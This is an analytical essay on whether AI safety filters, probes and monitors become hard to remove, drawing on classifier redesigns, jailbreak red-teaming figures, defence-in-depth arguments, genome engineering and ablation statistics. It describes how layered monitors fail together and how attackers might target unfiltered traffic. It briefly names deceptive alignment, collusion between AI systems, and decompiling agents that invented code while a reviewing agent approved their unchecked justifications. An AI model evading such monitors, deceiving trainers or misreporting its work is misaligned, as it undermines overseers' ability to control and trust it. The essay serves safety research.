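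*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system. The original input and output classifiers worked separately, so they could miss harm that was apparent only from the question and answer together. Anthropic replaced them with an "exchange" classifier that reads both. This needed no special training because the existing input classifier was already good at judging whole exchanges, an example of what Stoltzfus calls excess capacity. But it was larger than the old output classifier, and using it to read every answer raised the running cost by half.

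To save money, the team then put a smaller classifier in front of the large one, so that the large one read only the roughly 10% of traffic that the small one flagged. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a model writes, it computes many internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open model, the team estimated that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

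In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the exchange classifier. The probe's and classifier's scores then count almost equally towards the decision.

| System | Running cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
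| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The compute saving is large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4. It also reports that refusals of harmless questions fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, which overstates the improvement. The 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the old design again, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so the fall was closer to a third.

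The evidence that the new system is harder to break is also weaker than the table suggests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts and no universal jailbreak. They had found 13 weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old design. If the new system had the same rate, we would expect about 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. The two systems also protected different models. Still, nothing suggests that the cheaper system is easier to break than the one it replaced.

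### Is it the filter or the filtering that is load-bearing?

Claude on its own stopped only 14% of the artificial jailbreaks, so the system always needed some other component to block them. But neither of the original classifiers was essential, because another component could do its job. Deleting a part shows only whether the present system relies on it, as with the old product numbers in the example from Sculley and colleagues, so engineers also have to try a substitute to find out whether the part can be replaced.

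In December 2025, Anthropic tested a replacement filter on a month of live traffic in a "shadow deployment", where a new system scores real conversations without acting on them. This avoids a period with no protection, which makes replacing a filter much less risky than removing it.

The 14% figure comes from a version of Claude released in October 2024, seven months before Anthropic launched Opus 4 with its new classifiers. The classifiers therefore can't have caused that model's weakness against jailbreaks. The figure could serve as a baseline for testing later models with the classifiers off.

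The new design did add one kind of dependence, because a probe's weights fit the activations of one particular network, in this case Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects. An external classifier takes text as input, so developers can move it from one model to another, but they have to train a new probe for each new model. Further fine-tuning might also make an existing probe less accurate. Training a probe takes little compute, so the dependence is easy to reverse, but developers have to retest the probe whenever the model changes.

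### Models released because a filter exists

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical software. It hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. Anthropic released the public version, Fable 5, less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

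On the same day, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for vetted organisations only. It has the same weights as Fable 5 but no cybersecurity classifiers. Removing those classifiers from Fable 5 would therefore mean offering Mythos 5 to the public, which Anthropic considers too dangerous. In practice, if Anthropic removed the classifiers, it would have to withdraw the model.

This dependence came from a decision about who could use the model, and could have arisen without any weakening of the model's refusals. Before the launch, switching off the classifiers would not have let members of the public misuse Fable 5. After the launch it would have, but the conditions of use had changed between the two dates, so the case does not pass the two-date test.

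A release can still become harder to reverse over time. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 took one day to make a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Customers who plan their work around a model like this have more to lose if it is withdrawn. When Anthropic introduced the classifiers, it also began requiring that all traffic on its most capable models be kept for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It does this partly to catch attacks that span many requests and partly to reduce the classifiers' false alarms. Dropping this policy would make the classifiers harder to improve.

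Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after the launch, then restored it. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* reports that someone had apparently broken Fable 5's guardrails, but calls what happened next "somewhat unclear". The suspension is poor evidence of what Anthropic would do if a filter failed, because it was part of a dispute with the US government and also covered Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity classifiers.

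By November, inadequate filters were delaying new models. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring, so some internal uses depend on monitors too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues more generally that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on which safeguards its developers build and how they test them.

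In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is safe because its hacking abilities are too weak to do much damage, so the case for releasing it has to rest on the model's training, the safeguards around it and limits on who can use it.

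OpenAI wants to set out such arguments in safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk already used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release.

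A safety case can make a filter harder to remove. If a company argues that a model is safe to release because a filter catches nearly all of its harmful answers, anyone who wants to drop the filter must justify the release some other way. But the safety case also records why the filter is there, as Wallich and Douglas's debt cards would. If a later model rarely gives harmful answers, the company can see that the original reason no longer applies.

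This works only if developers can measure the risks well enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects unavoidable disputes over whether to block a model, given the current state of risk assessment. Lifland would rather slow AI development by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research. A developer that can't show a model is safe with a filter will also struggle to show it is safe without one, so the filter will stay.

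### Do developers train or test less because of a filter?

None of these accounts describes a developer that reduced its training or testing because a filter would catch the failures. Some of what Anthropic has published suggests the opposite. For the June launch, it ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5, the version with fewer filters, and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model was the same. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company later moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others were due to follow.

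These numbers don't separate work on filters and monitors from work on the model's own refusals. If most of the staff worked on filters and monitors, the company could spend much more on safety overall but less on the model's own refusals. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed its training methods, so outsiders can't easily check.

Some published safety results also cover only the complete system. One of Anthropic's outside partners found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful requests about cyberattacks, even when combined with any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Because the classifiers were running, this is good evidence about the product but little evidence about the model's own refusals.

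Running a filter beside a finished model doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't weaken the model. Any weakening would have to come from later training. For example, a developer might leave the filter on during reinforcement learning and score only the filtered output. If the model wrote 100 harmful answers and the filter replaced 95 of them with a polite refusal, the grader would penalise only five. The other 95 would score well, and training could reinforce the harmful answers that the filter had replaced. A developer can avoid this by scoring what the model wrote before the filter changed it.

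### Doctors who worked with AI

Human skills, unlike a model's weights, can change while an automated system does part of the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that operators are expected to take over when automation fails, but that the automation deprives them of the practice they need to do so well.

The best measured example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors' performance in examinations without AI changed after they began using it routinely in other examinations.

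The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study that looked back at the records of four centres in Poland that had introduced AI. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The records covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 examinations.

| | Examinations without AI | Found at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
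|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Three months after AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which would mean about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding one were still 31% lower.

This is very close to the two-date test. Suppose a clinic required a detection rate of 25%. Without AI, the doctors would have met that requirement at the first date but not at the second. If they met it with AI at both dates, the AI would have become load-bearing.

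But the centres did not assign examinations to AI at random. Patients in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas, and detection rates may vary with the season or may already have been falling. Doctors may also have chosen to use AI for particular kinds of patient, which would change who was examined without it. Three months is a short time, and the results come from one country. The review found no other study that directly measured whether doctors' unaided skills declined after they used AI, and treats the result as an early signal.

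The lesson applies more directly to an AI company's staff than to its models. Staff review flagged conversations, write attack tests and decide whether a refusal was justified. If a monitor makes nearly all of these judgements, they may get worse at noticing what it misses. A company could check by regularly giving reviewers a sample of conversations without the monitor's verdicts. If the reviewers' accuracy fell after the company introduced the monitor, and the conversations were no harder than before, that would be evidence of the same effect.

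### Why several layers can fail together

Developers add several layers partly so that one can catch what another misses, an approach called defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use a simple calculation to show that the benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose there are ten layers, each with a 10% chance of failing, and harm occurs only if all of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. If all ten layers fail under the same conditions, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single layer.

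Dung and Mai then compared seven methods for making models safe with seven conditions that could defeat them. One condition is deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends during training to share its developers' aims. Another is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other situations.

Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker model or a person to supervise a stronger model all fit easily into current training, and they have nearly the same weaknesses. Five of the seven conditions could defeat all three. A sixth, collusion between AI systems, could defeat the two that involve feedback from other AI systems. Combining these methods may therefore give less protection than one would expect from the number of layers.

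Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering looks for patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then adjusts them. Dung and Mai identify only one clear weakness that both methods share, which is that a model may draw dangerous lessons from its safety training and apply them in new situations. Six of the seven methods have this weakness.

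Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. The entries are their judgements, not measured failure rates. In the text they describe iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, but in the summary table they mark it as safe from both. They left out filters and monitors, but suggest these could be valuable because they work so differently from training.

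Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack exercises. The probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe had learned from similar examples. Adding a different kind of layer therefore helped more than adding another of the same kind, although new attacks might still defeat both the probe and the classifier.

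Different layers can also fail together if they depend on the same thing. The probe relies on the model's activations, so fine-tuning that changed how the model represents harm might weaken both the probe and the model's refusals without affecting the external classifier. Layers can fail together for administrative reasons too, as blocking and logging did on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

How far the layers' failures overlap also affects how hard each layer is to remove. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of dangerous answers:

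| Overlap between the two filters' misses | Missed with both filters | Missed after removing one | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what chance would produce | 1% | 10% | 10 times |
| Half of each filter's misses | 5% | 10% | 2 times |
| All of them | 10% | 10% | None |

If the system may miss no more than 2% of dangerous answers, only the first pair meets the standard, and it needs both filters to do so. Choosing layers that fail in different ways gives a developer better protection but makes it harder to remove any one of them. This dependence comes from good design, and it can exist from the first day without any decline in the filters or the model.

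## Does deliberate redesign defeat the ratchet?

In the toy calculation with 20 masked sites, a protein almost never regains its independence from its partner. But an engineer who knew the right sequence could set all 20 sites at once and then remove the partner.

Engineers can also accept the kind of temporary loss that kept complicated lineages from becoming simple again in the Aevol simulation. Heimersheim accepted such losses when removing GPT-2's normalisation. If an attempt fails, engineers can restore a saved copy, as OpenAI did when it returned to the previous version of GPT-4o. An evolving population cannot go back this way once a masked fault has spread to every member. Engineers can also record why they added a part, so that their successors can tell when the reason no longer applies. As a last resort, they can train a new model from random weights, though it may pick up old behaviours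 from its training data.

These powers are of little use to someone who doesn't know what to change and can't tell whether a change worked. Biologists have run into both problems when redesigning genomes.

### Engineered genomes

In 2005 Leon Chan, Sriram Kosuri and Drew Endy, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, refactored part of T7, a virus that infects bacteria. Refactoring means restructuring a system while keeping what it does. Some of T7's genes share letters of DNA, so a change to one gene can damage another. The team replaced 11,515 of the virus's roughly 40,000 letters with 12,179 letters of their own, which kept the genes apart. The new virus could still infect bacteria and reproduce. It had slightly more DNA than the original but was easier to modify.

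A team in Cambridge, England, went further in 2019 with the bacterium *E. coli*. The genetic code has 64 codons, and many are synonyms for the same building block. The team replaced codons with synonyms at 18,214 places to build a genome of four million letters that used only 61 codons. The design needed corrections at just seven positions. The bacterium could then live without a tRNA that had been essential. The team had reversed the process in Osawa and Jukes's model by first removing the tRNA's codon from every gene. In 2025 the same laboratory reduced the code to 57 codons.

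Mutation could have made any one of those changes, but a tRNA stays necessary until the last gene that needs it has changed, so natural selection doesn't favour the early steps. The engineers had a reason to take those steps, and because they knew the genetic code, they could choose a synonym for each codon before building anything.

Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States knew much less when they tried to build a cell with as few genes as possible. They started from JCVI-syn1.0, a version of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* with a synthetic genome of 901 genes. According to *Trimming the genomic fat*, they based their first minimal design on existing experiments and general knowledge of molecular biology, and it did not produce a living cell. They then inserted a piece of DNA into genes at random to see which disruptions the cells could tolerate. *Investigation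 of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* gives the results:

| Likely effect of losing the gene | Number of genes |
|---|---|
| Cell cannot live | 240 |
| Severe harm to growth | 48 |
| Some harm to growth | 126 |
| Very slight harm to growth | 55 |
| No clear harm | 432 |

Anyone who tests removals one at a time can underestimate the combined effect of losing many of the 229 genes in the middle rows. If losing each of 100 such genes slowed growth by only 1%, and the effects multiplied, the cell would grow at 37% of its original speed. Similarly, removing a hundred lines from a prompt, each with an effect too small to measure, could make the system much worse.

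Some genes in the bottom row were dispensable only as long as another gene remained. Biologists call two genes a synthetic lethal pair if the cell survives the loss of either but not of both. *Bacterial genome reductions* reports that researchers found such pairs in 2002 while deleting 6.8% of the *E. coli* genome. The 432 seemingly unnecessary genes in *Mycoplasma* make 93,096 possible pairs, which is a lot to test. The Venter team kept one gene from each pair it knew about, built a smaller genome, and repeated the disruption experiment on a cell with that genome. A gene whose backup is gone shows up as essential in this second round, which also identified 42 more genes that the team could remove.

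The final cell, JCVI-syn3.0, has 473 genes and takes about three hours to divide, compared with one hour for the original. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that when the team published it, 149 of its genes had no specific known function, and 79 of these did not fit even a broad category. Ten years later, in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) reported that about 15% of its protein-coding genes had unknown functions, and proposed functions for roughly a quarter of those. The cell also has two different kinds of protein that seem to move fats across its membrane, and nobody knows why it would need both.

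So engineers can halve a genome without understanding all of it, provided they have a quick test. Here the test was whether the cell grew in a nutrient-rich medium, and the genome is minimal only by that standard. Mushegian and colleagues note that a different environment could require different genes, and suggest that many of the lost secreted proteins had helped the bacterium deal with its host. Similarly, an AI system stripped down to whatever passes a set of evaluations might not be fit for much beyond them.

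The minimal cell and the recoded *E. coli* also differ in how their engineers handled dependence. The Cambridge team rewrote the *E. coli* genes that needed a tRNA so that the cell could do without it. To make the minimal cell, the Venter team mostly deleted unneeded genes and left the dependencies among the others in place. Deleting unused instructions from a prompt is like the Venter team's work. Removing an output filter that hides weak refusals would be more like the Cambridge team's, because the developer would have to repair the refusals first.

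### How AI makes reversal cheaper

Much of the work of removing an old part is figuring out what the code around it does, then checking that everything still works. AI has recently made both much easier.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. An ordinary test covers only the inputs someone tried, while a proof can cover every possible input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such proofs used to take years of expert effort and were impractical for most projects. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, or collections of code that other programs use.

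The work started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the test programs would not crash on any input under 64 MB, and Rocq, a separate program, checked the proofs. Nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a special language first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs along the way.

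Proofs like these could make it safer to remove old code. Suppose a library contains a check on the length of its input, and nobody remembers why. An engineer could delete the check and ask Claude to prove again that the program can't crash. If Claude succeeds, the check was not needed to prevent crashes. If Claude fails, the step it can't prove may show what the check was for. But the proof assumes a simplified computer that does one thing at a time, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

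AI can also write a replacement for an existing part. OpenNET reports that the same project produced a new interpreter, the software that runs a program, for a subset of Python. Its results matched those of the standard interpreter on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and the roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases.

Hobbyists have used AI to decompile programs, usually video games, which means rebuilding readable source code from the finished program without having the original source. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes the administrator of decomp.dev, a site for such projects, as saying that even a moderately sized game used to take several people years. The site announced in October 2026 that it was closing because AI had made the work so easy that the community had fallen apart. TechSpot's *Decompilation on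 Steroids* adds that for many of the celebrated results, volunteers had already worked for five or six years and AI completed the last part.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using four AI agents to decompile a first-person shooter, with three writing code and one reviewing it. After a month they had covered about 80% of the game, which started up, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic and left out other logic that seemed unnecessary. They had also replaced a simple way of reading settings with one orders of magnitude slower.

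The reviewing agent approved much of this, partly because it accepted without checking the comments that the other agents had written to justify their changes. Comments giving the reason for each instruction kept prompts short in Chakrabarti's experiments, but in Heumann's project comments helped mistakes get through review. A record of why a part exists is therefore useful only if someone can check that the reason is true.

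Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic test of whether each rebuilt function behaved the same as the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that 83% of the game's functions now match the original byte for byte. This result is much stronger than the earlier 80%, which counted rebuilt functions whether or not they were correct.

### The need for an automatic check

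Software can check both the proofs and the decompiled games. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs suits language models particularly well because the proof checker rejects any nonsense they produce and they have to try again. A decompiling agent can similarly keep trying until its code compiles to the same bytes as the original. TechSpot suggests that this approach works wherever someone can compare old and new outputs, including the overnight processing that banks run on very old software.

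But a check can pass and still establish very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for simple coding tasks in a form that a verifier could check. On one benchmark the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separate definition of the task, and 94.7% contained no statement of what the result should be, largely because the method, which the team had copied from earlier research, didn't require one. The verifier had confirmed, for example, that these programs would eventually finish, but not that their answers were right.

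A formal goal can also be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the formal goal requires only that the answer not be negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. Their own system always tied the proof to a definition of the task, yet 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

This problem is severe for a developer who wants to remove a safety layer, because "still safe" is not an exact standard like "the same bytes as before". The developer can't prove that a model without its filter will never help with a weapon, so the usual alternative is to count the system's failures with and without the filter.

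### The statistics of ablation

Counting failures with and without a safety layer works well when the failures are common but badly when they are rare. Suppose a system gives a dangerous answer to 1 request in 100,000 with the layer and to 2 in 100,000 without it. If a developer sends 100,000 requests to each version, there is about a 39% chance that the version without the layer will produce no more dangerous answers than the version with it. The developer could easily conclude that the layer is useless even though it prevents half of the dangerous answers.

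The standard formula for the number of requests needed per version is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates with and without the layer. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 1 and 2 in 100,000, the answer is about 2.4 million requests for each version. The developer would then expect roughly 24 dangerous answers with the layer and 47 without it.

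The number of requests rises in proportion as failures get rarer:

| Failure rate with the layer | Failure rate without it | Requests needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 240,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 24 million |

A large company can afford some of this. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi paid about 12 cents per run to find out whether old fixes were still needed, and at that price 4.7 million runs would cost around $560,000. Grading the answers is also difficult. An automatic grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000 will produce about 2,400 false alarms for each version, and people will have to find the few dozen real failures among them.

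Developers need fewer requests if they choose ones more likely to cause failures. If the system fails on 1% of a set of attacks, 2,300 attacks per version would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. But the test wouldn't measure how often ordinary users would encounter the problem, and it wouldn't cover attacks that nobody had thought to include.

Testing takes even more requests when one layer can make up for the loss of another, because layers then have to be removed in pairs as well as singly. A stack of ten safety layers has 45 pairs, and removing each pair in turn would take more than 100 million requests at the precision in the example. The Venter team's approach of retesting everything after each round of removals would take fewer requests, but it finds such a pair only after one of the two layers has been removed.

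Developers can test filters better by leaving them on. They can let two filters read all the same traffic and record both verdicts, even when one has already blocked the answer. The records then show which dangerous answers would have got through with either filter off, or with both off. This doesn't work for system prompts or training, because removing them changes what the model writes.

### Blame, contracts and rules

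Even a developer with good evidence may have little reason to act on it. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of a serious incident each year with a filter in place, and removing the filter raises this to 1.5%. If an incident happens in the year after the removal, there is only a one-in-three chance that the removal caused it. The person who approved the removal will probably get the blame anyway. Someone who keeps a useless filter is in a more comfortable position, because it causes thousands of small annoyances for other people.

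This argument fits the research on safety clutter, but it doesn't mean safeguards can't be removed. User complaints can lead a developer to cut them back, as when Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter. Complaints are less likely to have this effect when a filter costs money or slows the system down without blocking anything users notice.

Organizations that the developer doesn't control can also come to depend on a safety layer. A hospital might buy an AI system because the contract promises that a filter will screen advice about drug doses, and may then decide that its staff needn't check that advice. If the developer later trains a model that handles doses reliably by itself, the filter is technically unnecessary, but removing it would still break the contract, and the hospital would have to review its procedures. A regulator or an insurer might also require the filter.

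Companies' own policies can also make safeguards harder to remove. Anthropic requires the same weapons protections on every model at least as capable as Opus 4, so dropping them from one model takes a change of policy as well as a change of software. Some of this difficulty is intentional, because the rule is meant to stop people from removing a safeguard in a hurry. It becomes a problem if the rule requires a particular filter. A rule that instead set a maximum failure rate would limit how much harm gets through and let the developer replace the filter with something better.

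AI does little to reduce obstacles of this kind. It can rewrite a library in weeks, but that doesn't make customers accept a new contract or protect anyone from blame. As reversal takes less technical work, these obstacles will probably account for more of the remaining difficulty.

### Keeping layers removable

Testing the lower layers with the upper layers turned off is the best supported of the practices that might prevent a ratchet. Tests without the system prompt revealed Fable 5.1's weakness. A developer who runs such tests on every version can repair a decline while it is still small. However, the tests only detect changes of about a percentage point or more, and the table of sample sizes applies to them as it does to any other ablation.

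They also can't replace tests of the complete product. After the problems with Claude Code in the spring of 2026, Anthropic decided that more of its staff should use the exact public version instead of the different version they had been using to test new features. The bug that erased the model's earlier reasoning had passed several human and automated reviews, and finding the cause took over a week. Opus 4.7 later found the bug when given all the relevant code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. AI review may therefore make it easier to trace the effects of a change, including the removal of a part.

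Staged removal means switching a layer off for a small share of users, or for short periods, before removing it. Google does this with old systems, and Anthropic promised slower releases for Claude Code, with "soak periods" that give problems time to appear.

A staged removal takes much longer to reveal rare failures than common ones. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and its developer removes a layer for 1% of them, or 10,000 a day. If the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the developer will have enough data to detect the increase within six hours. If it doubles from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, collecting enough data will take about eight months. For rare harms, a staged removal therefore limits the damage but gives little warning. It is also a poor way to test protection against attackers, who may look for the unprotected share of the service and need to succeed only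 once. Shadow tests, like the one Anthropic ran before replacing its classifiers, avoid that danger because the old filter keeps working throughout.

The evidence for expiry dates is weaker. A rule with an expiry date lapses unless someone justifies it again by then. This could counteract the pattern Chakrabarti found in instruction files, where programmers became less likely to delete an instruction the longer it had been there. Expiry dates would suit rules that correct a particular model's faults, since a newer model may not have them and rechecking takes little work. But the case for expiry dates is inferred from how rules accumulate, not from a comparison of teams that use them with teams that don't. People may also renew every rule automatically, especially if they expect blame for letting one lapse. A safeguard against a rare catastrophe should never disappear because someone missed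 a deadline, so for those safeguards the date should only trigger a review.

Engineers have long used interfaces that let them replace one part of a system without changing the rest. Frank describes a pattern that the control theorist John Doyle compared to an hourglass. Mobile phones have many kinds of hardware and run many kinds of software, but nearly all of the software reaches the hardware through a small set of standard protocols in the operating system. For example, a program stores a photograph through the operating system, which handles the details of the memory chips, so manufacturers can change the chips without breaking the program.

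In an AI stack, a classifier that scores text has this kind of standard interface, but a probe fitted to one model's activations does not. A standard interface doesn't reduce the need for a filter, since any replacement has to catch the same failures. The interface itself also becomes very hard to change. In Frank's example, the protocols at the narrow part of the hourglass vary little from phone to phone because everything above and below relies on them.

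### When redundancy is the purpose

Some layers are backups, like the second disk in a storage array, and should look unnecessary while the main part is working. An ablation that removes a backup during that time will show no effect, even if the backup is good. Engineers can test the backup by switching off the main part, in a shadow test or on a copy of the system, and measuring how much the backup catches.

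The minimal cell shows that removing everything that seems dispensable can do harm. JCVI-syn3.0 grew slowly and formed irregular filaments. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* reports that researchers put 19 genes back to make a healthier strain, JCVI-syn3A, which divides in about two hours. A strain of *E. coli* that had lost 29.7% of its genome took almost twice as long to divide as its parent and had an abnormal shape. According to *Bacterial genome reductions*, this was the first sign that the smallest possible genome might not be the most useful.

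Redundancy can even make a system easier to change. A developer with spare filters can take one out of service and rebuild it while the others protect users, just as an operator can replace a failed disk while the array keeps running. If the system needs two filters to meet its standard, the developer will need a third to keep meeting it during the rebuild. The spare filter can also hide a decline in the other two, so the developer has to keep measuring what each one catches by itself.
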